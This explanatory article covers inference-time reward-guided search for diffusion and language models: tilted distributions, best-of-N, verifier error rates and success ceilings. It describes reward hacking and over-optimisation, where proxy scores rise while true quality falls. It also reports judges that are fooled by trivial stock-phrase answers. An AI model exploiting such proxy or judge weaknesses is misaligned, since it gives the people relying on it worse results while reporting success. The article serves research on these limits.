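# Inference-time reward-guided search for diffusion and language models, and how unreliable rewards limit it

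## What reward-guided search does

Reward-guided search is a way to get better outputs from a generative model, such as one that writes text or makes images, without changing the model. The model generates many candidates, or the beginnings of them, and a separate program gives each one a score, called the reward. The search then continues with those that score well. Much of the literature classes this as test-time scaling, which *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) defines as using additional computation while a model is in use, without modifying its weights. Every candidate comes from the unchanged generator, called the base model, so a search can find only outputs that the base model can produce, including those it would produce on its own only once in a thousand tries.

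### Generation in steps

An autoregressive language model writes from left to right. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the text ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because each draw is random, the same partial text can lead to many different endings. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the possibilities as a tree, with the empty text at the root, partial texts at the forks and finished answers at the leaves.

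A diffusion model works on the whole image at once. In training, developers repeatedly add a little random noise to real images until only noise remains, and they train a neural network to reverse the process. *Image Generation Models* (2026) uses the usual comparison for the noising, a sugar cube slowly dissolving in a cup of tea. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network over many steps. In the standard version, described in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the network predicts the finished image from the current noisy one. The next state is a weighted mix of the current state and that prediction, plus a little fresh noise, until only the prediction is left at the last step.

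Flow models follow a deterministic path, so the starting noise alone determines the image. But according to *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026), they have random counterparts with the same distribution at every step. Some language models also work by diffusion, starting with every token masked and filling them in over several rounds.

All of these produce an output through a long series of steps, and a search can branch wherever a step is random. It can develop several unfinished outputs side by side, score them, copy the promising ones and drop the rest. Feynman–Kac steering, a method in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025), does this with partly generated images. Such a search can need far fewer steps than one that scores only finished outputs. Suppose an answer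 takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. A user who scores only finished answers will need about a million attempts (2 to the power 20) to get one that is fully correct. If a score reliably separated right from wrong after every step, the user would need two tries per step on average, or 40 steps in all. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the advantage of step-by-step selection can grow exponentially with length, provided the scores are exact.

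Partial outputs can seldom be scored directly, since a half-written proof has no answer to check and a half-denoised image is blurry. Diffusion models have some advantage because a reward built for finished images can score the network's own prediction of the finished image (the denoised estimate). Text usually requires training a separate model to judge partial work, such as a process reward model that scores reasoning step by step. Either kind of score can be wrong. Jeon and Tao (2026) point out in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* that such errors make a search discard promising continuations, and that a search which only moves forward cannot return to them.

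### Reward and true quality

An output's true quality is how well it meets the user's goal, such as getting a correct answer or a picture that people prefer. The search usually cannot measure true quality while it runs, so it computes a reward that approximates it, which many papers call a proxy reward. For mathematics and code, the reward often comes from a verifier, which assesses whether an answer is correct. For images, it typically comes from a model trained on human preferences. Protein designers use a confidence score from AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, as a proxy for stability.

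Some of the gap comes from what the reward leaves out. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a test suite that checks only some of a program's requirements. It also describes a production system in which an automatic prompt revision raised a judge model's pass rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system's precision in identifying defects, which was the goal, had not changed.

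The gap also appears in image search. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) ran the same search with eight different rewards, then scored the images on all of the measures. Every reward improved on the images made without search, but each did best on its own measure, so part of every gain was specific to the reward that guided the search. An average of all eight usually came second on any single measure and ranked best overall.

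Selection worsens the effect of reward errors. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. The top-scoring candidate is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high. Adding candidates strengthens both tendencies.

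### Search compared with fine-tuning

The main alternative to search is to fine-tune the model on the reward, which means training it further, often by reinforcement learning, to change its weights so that high-reward outputs become more common. Singhal and colleagues object that this needs expensive training and ties the model to a single reward, so a user who changes the objective has to train again. Search needs no training once a reward exists, and the user can change the reward from one prompt to the next. Search also works with rewards that are hard to train on. In molecular design, much of the useful feedback comes from physics simulations, which give a score but no gradient to show which small changes would improve it. Uehara and colleagues report from experience that fine-tuning on such feedback is still difficult.

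However, search requires extra computation for every output. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) stresses that one image may take many denoising runs and many reward evaluations. A larger pool of candidates raises both the chance of a high-reward sample and the amount of computation, a trade-off central to *Rethinking Test Time Scaling for Flow-Matching Generative Models* (2025). A fine-tuned model needs no more computation per output than it did before fine-tuning, so there is a good case for training when someone needs millions of images under one fixed reward. A middle option, which Uehara and colleagues call policy distillation, is to run the search for a while and then train the model to imitate it.

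### The tilted distribution

Fine-tuning and search can share the same ideal target. Chasing reward alone would be unwise, because the base model carries information of its own: it has learned what real text or real images look like, and the reward may know nothing about that. So the usual objective asks for high reward and charges a price for moving away from the base model. Write *p* for the base model's distribution over outputs, *q* for the distribution that the search should produce, and *r* for the reward. The aim is to choose *q* so as to maximise

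$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term is the average reward of outputs drawn from *q*. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far *q* has moved from *p*. It is the average, over outputs drawn from *q*, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under *q* to its probability under *p*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It grows as *q* puts more weight on outputs that the base model rarely produces, and it is infinite if *q* gives any probability to an output that the base model never produces. Beta sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

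The solution is the tilted distribution,

$$p_\beta(x)=\frac{p(x)\,\exp(r(x)/\beta)}{Z},$$

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each output keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward. The proof, which Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, gives in a few lines, rewrites the objective as

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta).$$

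Only the second term depends on *q*, and it does least harm when it is zero, which happens exactly when *q* equals the tilted distribution. A large beta keeps the result close to the base model and a small one favours reward more strongly. (Notation varies. Uehara and colleagues write alpha for beta, Khalaf and colleagues use lambda for 1/beta, and Lu's beta is the inverse of the one here.)

Sampling from the target distribution is hard because computing *Z* requires adding up a term for every possible output, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. A simple approximation is to draw many finished outputs from the base model, weight each by exp(r/beta), and pick one at random in proportion to its weight. This converges to the right distribution as the number of draws grows. When high-reward outputs are rare, however, a handful of draws carry nearly all the weight,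 which is a second reason to intervene earlier, while the outputs are still unfinished.

Sampling from the tilted distribution is a different task from finding the single output with the highest reward. If half of the probability sits around one kind of good answer and half around another, an optimiser can correctly return either kind, but a sampler has to return each about half the time. Maximisation is the limit of the tilt as beta goes to zero. Singhal and colleagues note that if one output has the top reward, the distribution then collapses onto it. Best-of-N draws N finished outputs and returns the one with the highest reward, but with a modest N it stays fairly near the base model.

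Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which algorithms designed to maximise reward obtain less of it than algorithms designed to sample, even with exact scores for partial texts. They also cite evidence that sampling is more robust to imperfect scores.

### Four outputs and one wrong score

As a small example, suppose the base model can produce four outputs, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rewards for A, B and C are correct, but D's true quality is 0.

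At beta = 1, the tilt multiplies the four probabilities by 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which gives 0.50, 0.82, 1.11 and 1.00. These add up to 3.43, so dividing each by 3.43 turns them back into probabilities. Smaller values of beta make the factors rise more steeply.

| Setting | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | Expected true quality | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
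| beta = 1 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| beta = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 2.55 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
| beta = 0.25 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.11 | 2.72 |

The row for beta = 1 also provides a check on the theory. Its objective is 1.76 − 0.53 = 1.23. The base model would score 0.75, and a rule that always returned D would score almost exactly 0, because its divergence of 3.00 cancels its reward of 3.

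The expected reward rises with each row of the table. True quality rises at first, because the tilt takes probability from the worthless A and more than doubles the share of C. Then D starts to take probability from C as well, and by beta = 0.5 the whole gain is lost. True quality is highest close to beta = 1. If D had been scored correctly, true quality would have kept rising, to 1.23, 1.70 and 1.96 in the three tilted rows.

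Over-optimisation is the stage of a search at which the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In the example, it begins just above beta = 1. Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold. Searching harder beyond it moves the output further from the base model without improving true quality. Some papers use "over-optimisation" only when true quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it this way, as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it.

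Even an error that almost never appears in ordinary samples can determine the result if the search is strong enough. If D were a hundred times less likely, with a base probability of 0.0005 and the difference added to C, true quality would still be 1.74 at beta = 0.25, and a user who stopped there would see nothing wrong. At beta = 0.1, true quality would fall to 0.04.

If the reward is too high by the same amount for every output, the excess cancels in *Z* and doesn't affect the tilt. Wahi makes the same point about best-of-N. An error matters when it changes which outputs score higher than others. Khalaf and colleagues show that, for a broad class of selection methods, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout as the search pushes harder.

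Unreliable rewards also affect fine-tuning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run on medical questions in which the reward came from a list of grading criteria. An independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the reward kept rising to 72%.

Errors in the reward, over-optimisation of it, and the compute needed to generate and score branches limit how much a search can improve outputs. These limits suggest measuring the reward's errors first, then choosing a search method, then setting the compute budget, and finally using a measure other than the reward to check that higher-scoring outputs are better.

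## Measuring a verifier's errors and predicting what repeated sampling can gain

The simplest reward-guided search draws N finished answers and returns one that a verifier accepts. Its value depends on the base model's accuracy and the verifier's error rate. A user can measure both on a small sample before running the search, then use them to calculate an upper limit on the success rate, however many answers are drawn.

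### The labelled pilot

The sample is a labelled pilot: a set of problems, several answers to each from the base model, and a label for every answer that records whether it is correct. The labels can come from a source too slow or costly to use during the search, such as a longer test suite or a human expert. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, typically uses 8 to 64 answers per problem. The user also runs the verifier on each answer and then estimates three rates for each problem:

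- the solve rate *p*, the share of all answers that are correct;
- the true positive rate *t*, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts;
- the false positive rate *f*, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

Suppose the model gives 32 answers to a problem and 8 are correct. The verifier accepts 7 of those 8, and 2 of the 24 wrong ones. Then *p* is 0.25, *t* is about 0.88 and *f* is about 0.08.

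Counts this small are noisy. If the true *f* were 0.05, the verifier would still accept none of 24 wrong answers about 29% of the time, and the user would think it was perfect. Iyengar addresses this with empirical Bayes, which fits a distribution of the rate over all the problems in the pilot and combines it with each problem's counts. A problem with no false acceptances then gets a small positive estimate of *f* instead of zero.

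The wrong answers in the pilot should come from the base model itself. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, points out that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones a particular model tends to make. The danger is greatest when the model and verifier come from the same family. Han cites measurements on 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source.

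### The success formula

Suppose the user draws N answers to one problem and returns one at random from those that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the search returns nothing, which counts as a failure. Each draw yields a correct answer that the verifier accepts with probability *a* = *tp*, and a wrong answer that it accepts with probability *f*(1 − *p*). The total probability of an acceptance is therefore

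$$s = a + f(1-p).$$

The verifier rejects all N answers with probability (1 − *s*)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^N. An accepted answer is correct with probability *a*/*s*, however many others the verifier has accepted, so a random choice among them is correct with the same probability. Multiplying the two gives the success rate:

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

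As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches *a*/*s*, the precision ceiling. More samples make it more likely that the verifier accepts an answer, but not that an accepted answer is correct.

The table shows this calculation for a verifier with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05. Coverage, 1 − (1 − *p*)^N, is the probability that at least one of the N answers is correct. It is also the success rate of a search with a perfect verifier.

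| Solve rate *p* | Coverage, N = 10 | Success, N = 10 | Coverage, N = 100 | Success, N = 100 | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.75 | >0.99 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At *p* = 0.2, *a* is 0.18 and *s* is 0.22, so the ceiling is about 0.82, and ten samples reach 0.75. With the same verifier at *p* = 0.01, a hundred samples contain a correct answer 63% of the time, but the search returns a correct one only 15% of the time, because accepted wrong answers outnumber accepted right ones by more than five to one.

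A search that stops at the first accepted answer has the same success rate and takes less compute. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a search needs 1/*s* draws on average if it continues until an answer passes. That is between four and five draws at *p* = 0.2 and about 17 at *p* = 0.01.

The ceiling is easier to reason about as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are

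$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f},$$

so the verifier multiplies the base model's odds by *t*/*f*, which is 18 in the table. On hard problems almost everything depends on *f*. At *p* = 0.01, a verifier that accepted every correct answer would raise the ceiling only from 0.15 to 0.17, whereas halving *f* would raise it to 0.27. A ceiling of 0.9 would need a *t*/*f* of about 890, or roughly one false acceptance per thousand wrong answers.

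Real verifiers are often far from this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that one language model used as a verifier on the MATH-500 problem set accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a *t*/*f* of only 2.5. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones, for a *t*/*f* of about 30. At a solve rate of 0.2, the formula gives ceilings of 0.38 for the first verifier and 0.88 for AceMath. A user who can draw enough samples to replace the discarded correct answers should prefer the stricter verifier. However, the comparison probably overstates AceMath's advantage, because the wrong answers it was tested on were synthetic corruptions, not a model's natural mistakes.

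With a single sample, a verifier cannot raise the success rate, because the rate with the verifier is *tp*, which is never more than *p*. Iyengar tested this case on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Filtering one attempt per issue through a language-model verifier lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

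If the pilot shows a weak verifier, more sampling may be the wrong remedy. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on hard programming problems with artificial verifiers that rejected 0, 25, 50 or 75% of wrong answers. Even if such verifiers accepted every correct answer, their ceilings at *p* = 0.2 would be 0.20, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.50. The paper's alternative briefly trains the model on practice problems that it writes itself, using the target problem as a guide. Without any verifier, this raised the average share of correct answers by 35 percentage points, though the gains did not extend to problems that the base model almost never solved. Unlike search, this training changes the model's weights for every problem.

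The formula assumes that the answers to a given problem are independent draws. Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers break this assumption and may bias the forecast, especially at large N. The formula also applies only when the final answer is chosen at random from the accepted ones. If a search returns the top-scoring answer instead, its ceiling depends on how often answers with the very highest scores are correct.

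### Why averages mislead

Iyengar tested the formula on published model outputs from seven benchmarks and 26 models. The data for MATH, a set of competition problems, include 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems. With enough samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) reached 98%. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, stayed near 43%, because more samples don't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

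The same model solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that solve rate, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Measured coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Putting the average *p* into the formula therefore gives a forecast that is much too high. Applying the formula to each problem separately and averaging the resulting success rates avoids this error.

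False positive rates also vary from problem to problem. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, against both the public tests that contestants see and the full test suite. The public tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems but many for a few, so an average *f* would not describe either group accurately.

The error rates can also vary with question difficulty, and averaging hides this. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both *t* and *f* changed with difficulty for a group of language-model judges. When Iyengar averaged the rates over all questions, the formula predicted that nine judge calls per answer instead of one would raise the success rate by 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 percentage points at N = 4, 16 and 64. The actual gains were 1.2, 3.3 and 4.8 points. Predictions that kept each pilot question's answers together with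 the judges' verdicts on them were gains of 1.2, 3.3 and 4.6 points.

Pooling results across problems can also make a verifier that gives numerical scores look more accurate than it is. A common measure of ranking accuracy is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. For the SWE-Bench verifier, Iyengar found that this was 0.79 when all issues were pooled, but 0.75 when only patches for the same issue were compared. The pooled figure includes easy comparisons, such as a correct patch for an easy issue against a wrong patch for a hard one. Search never involves those comparisons because all its candidates address the same issue, so the within-issue figure is the relevant one.

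With these precautions, small pilots give useful forecasts of the plateau. Iyengar used 32 samples per problem and a simulated verifier to predict success at up to 8,192 samples, with an average error of 1.9 points. A power law fitted to the pilot's results was off by 7.6 points because it kept rising where actual success levelled off. With the real CodeContests tests, Iyengar's method was better by only 0.6 points, and the power law was slightly better at predicting coverage alone.

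### Weak tests and stronger generators

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that weak unit tests cap what repeated sampling can achieve. The researchers used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, as the verifier. They then checked whether programs were really correct with much longer hidden test suites. One wrong program was supposed to return only the positive numbers from a list, but it converted decimals to integers. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

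Weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong. For some of these models, accuracy among accepted programs was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Such a model cannot match GPT-4o however many samples it draws, because its success rate cannot exceed its accuracy among accepted programs.

Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the tests. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computation. Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

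About 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. Most of the easy tasks then drop out, and hard tasks make up 83% of those still open. The share of passing programs that are wrong therefore rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third, even though the verifier's error rates stay fixed. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts.

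Stronger models have a higher *f*, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that *f* rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and that ranking 17 models by *f* gave almost the same order as ranking them by ability (a rank correlation of 0.97). Iyengar calls *f* the "false positive rate" and presents the result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' comparison of models. But Stroebl and colleagues use that term for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger.

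Both findings can hold at once. As an illustration, suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, the tests accept every correct program, and Iyengar's two values of *f* apply. Out of 1,000 programs from the weak model, 100 are correct and about 14 of the 900 wrong ones pass, so 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. The strong model writes 850 correct programs, and about 47 of its 150 wrong ones pass, so 5% of its accepted programs are wrong. A wrong program from the strong model is about twenty times as likely to pass, but the strong model's accepted programs include a smaller share of wrong ones because it writes far fewer wrong programs and far more correct ones.

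Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found the same rise in *f* with language models as verifiers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct answer, its *t*/*f* would be about 3.1 for the weaker generator and 1.2 for the stronger one. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to weak models contradicting themselves, which a verifier can spot, while strong models carry an early mistake consistently through a well-structured solution.

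Verification therefore helps weaker generators most. On fairly easy mathematics problems, selecting answers with GPT-4o as the verifier cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. But in the same experiments, GPT-4o helped little more than a 7-billion-parameter verifier on the hardest problems or with the strongest generators. On hard problems, verifiers often produced an incorrect reference answer and rejected correct answers that differed from it.

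Iyengar adds a refinement for verifiers that give a numerical score. With a fixed acceptance threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, which is what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. Adjusting the threshold can correct for that, but a pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust. In either case, a user who changes the generator needs a new pilot.

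### Asking more judges

One way to lower *f* is to run the verifier several times, or run several verifiers, and accept an answer only if a majority of the verdicts are positive. This works well when errors are independent, but in practice they tend to occur on the same answers.

Suppose each answer has its own probability that a random judge call accepts it. As the number of calls grows, majority voting accepts every answer whose probability is above one half and rejects every answer whose probability is below it. Voting therefore removes wrong answers that the judge accepts only occasionally, but it accepts more reliably the wrong answers that pass on most calls. This implies Iyengar's condition that extra calls lower the precision ceiling exactly when they raise *f* by a larger factor than *t*.

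In an example from Iyengar's proof, each call accepts 60% of wrong answers with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.05, so a single call has an *f* of 0.47. A vote over many calls accepts all of the first group and none of the second, which raises *f* to 0.60. At a solve rate of 0.4, voting lowers the ceiling from 0.56 to 0.50 if every call accepts the same 90% of correct answers, because *t* stays at 0.9. But if each call accepts any given correct answer with probability 0.6, voting raises *t* from 0.6 to 1, and the ceiling rises from 0.46 to 0.53 despite the higher *f*.

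Both kinds of behaviour appear with real judges. For MATH-500, Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of them. Replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised *f* from 0.507 to 0.534 and *t* from 0.931 to 0.955. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly moved and measured success changed by at most 0.3 points. The extra calls therefore wasted computation more than they reduced accuracy. On GPQA, where fewer wrong answers misled most of the judges, nine calls cut *f* by a quarter, raised *t* by 7% and produced the gains of up to 4.8 points described above.

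Judges from different companies are less independent than they look. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families three sets of 1,000 language questions on which 100 people had already voted. Errors on the first set had an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of judges. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges with average correlation φ is

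$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi},$$

which gives 2.2 for the nine judges and can never exceed 2.6, however many similar judges join. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. On the other two sets the best single judge beat the panel. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

Some systems are stricter and return an answer only if every check accepts it. Correlated errors make this rule less precise, because wrong answers that pass the early checks are also likely to pass the later ones. Han calculated the effect for an example in which half of all answers are correct, each check passes 30% of wrong ones, and verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Five of these checks give 95.3% precision, compared with 99.8% if they were independent. Ten give 98.2%, compared with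 99.9994%.

Han's analysis, which is mathematical with synthetic tests, shows that precision has a ceiling even if only a small share of wrong answers pass every check. If 1% of wrong answers and all correct answers pass every check, precision cannot exceed 0.96 at a solve rate of 0.2, or 0.50 at a solve rate of 0.01. Real checks also reject some correct answers. Adding checks eventually lowers precision if wrong answers that almost always pass outnumber correct ones that do.

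Repeated judging can still improve selection, as Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. Their method shows the judge two attempts at the same task and asks it to score each on a 20-level scale. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely level, but this method averages all the levels, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. It then averages the scores over repeated calls and three criteria: whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether the output is right, and whether the logs show errors.

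On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, the judge preferred a successful attempt to a failed one in 77.5% of comparisons with finer scoring, up from 73.1%. Increasing the number of calls from 1 to 16 raised this rate from 74.7% to 77.5%. Combining the three criteria gave 78.3%, against about 76% for the best single one. Much of the benefit came from breaking ties, since an ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons.

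The effect on the final answer was smaller. With five attempts per task from GPT-5.5, the average attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and always choosing the best attempt would have raised this to 92.1%. The full method reached 86.5%, a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, with three attempts from different models, the method raised the success rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, a quarter of the possible gain, since perfect selection would have reached 84.4%.

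These gains are compatible with Iyengar's and Kohli's results. Averaging over repeated calls removes the random part of a judge's error but not any consistent bias, as Kwok and colleagues note. In one of their examples, a single call ranked the correct attempt higher 77 times out of 100, so an average over many calls would almost certainly get the order right. If the judge had favoured the wrong attempt that often, the average would have been just as reliably wrong. To find out which case is more common, the user can run a pilot, calling the judge several times on each labelled answer and counting the wrong answers that most calls accept. If there are many, further calls to similar judges are a poor use of the budget.

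A different kind of evidence is more promising than more of the same checks, and Han recommends changing the model family or using outside tools to get it. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) uses tools to help small language models, which often fail to check plain arithmetic. The small model writes a program to redo a solution's calculations, the system discards solutions that fail, and a reward model scores the rest. With this filter and repeated sampling, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one on MATH.

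### Checks that are almost exact

A formal proof checker comes closest to a verifier with no false positives. Lean, a widely used example, requires the theorem and its proof in a precise formal language and checks every step against fixed logical rules. If *f* is zero, *s* equals *a*, the precision ceiling is 1, and the success formula reduces to 1 − (1 − *tp*)^N. With *p* = 0.01 and *t* = 0.9, success is 0.60 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500. The verifier in the table reached 0.15 at N = 100.

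A checker may still fail to confirm a valid proof, for example because it runs out of time. Stroebl and colleagues consider such false negatives less of a problem, since the user can draw more samples until a correct proof passes. More samples would not help on a problem where the checker rejected every correct proof the model could write. Otherwise, the base model's rate of producing valid proofs limits the search.

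A proof checker also stays accurate no matter how the program that writes the proofs was chosen or trained, because the soundness of the logic limits its false acceptances (*Odds Law*, 2026). Learned judges have no such guarantee. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3-70B, used as a judge, accepted on average 80.6% of attacks in which the "answer" was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. A pilot would miss this weakness because the base model hardly ever gives such answers, but a strong search or a training run can still find them.

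A proof checker cannot establish that the formal theorem means what the user intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a user who forgets this may receive a valid proof of a different theorem. Contradictory assumptions are worse, since any conclusion follows from them. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because every candidate proves the same faulty statement, and a search may succeed quickly because that statement is easier to prove than the intended one. If the model writes the formal statement as well as the proof, mistranslations reintroduce false positives. To estimate how common they are, someone who understands the original question has to label a pilot sample of the model's formal statements.

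## Choosing by a numerical score without over-optimising it

When a reward model scores every answer numerically, the search can use best-of-N, which returns the top-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one. Best-of-N needs no acceptance threshold, so N is the only setting. As N grows, the success rate can rise and then fall, instead of levelling off at the precision ceiling.

### How far best-of-N moves from the base model

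Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Suppose *u* is an answer's percentile by score among all the base model's answers, so that a single random answer has a *u* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of N random percentiles has density $Nu^{N-1}$. That is also the factor by which best-of-N makes an answer at that percentile more likely than the base model does. The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of this factor. Since log *u* averages −1/N for the highest of N draws,

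$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N+(N-1)\left(-\tfrac1N\right)=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This gives a divergence of 1.40 at N = 10, 3.62 at N = 100 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. It grows only with the logarithm of N, so best-of-N stays fairly close to the base model.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation assumes that the same output never comes up twice. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-N can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. This condition usually holds for long texts but often fails for one-word answers.

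Beirami and colleagues also show that the answer chosen from N draws outscores a random base-model answer at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is already 99% at N = 99. Further draws mostly replace a very high-scoring answer with one that scores slightly higher, so the result depends more and more on how well the reward model ranks the highest-scoring answers.

### The rise and fall of true quality

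An early experiment showed both the gain from choosing by score and its limit. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, used it to generate 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to predict whether a solution was correct. For each new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest predicted chance of being correct.

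When the solution with the highest verifier score was used as its answer, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then declined. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a larger search is more likely to find.

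The verifier's training labels may help explain why it was easy to fool. They depended only on the final answer, so some solutions with flawed reasoning counted as correct. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggests that the verifiers relied more on coarse cues than on careful checking. Choosing the final answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions improved accuracy. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200.

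Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline systematically. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then ran best-of-N with each proxy and recorded the gold score of the chosen answers.

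With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the base model followed

$$G=d\,(\alpha-\gamma d),$$

where α and γ are constants fitted for each proxy. (In the paper, γ is called beta.) The researchers chose this formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

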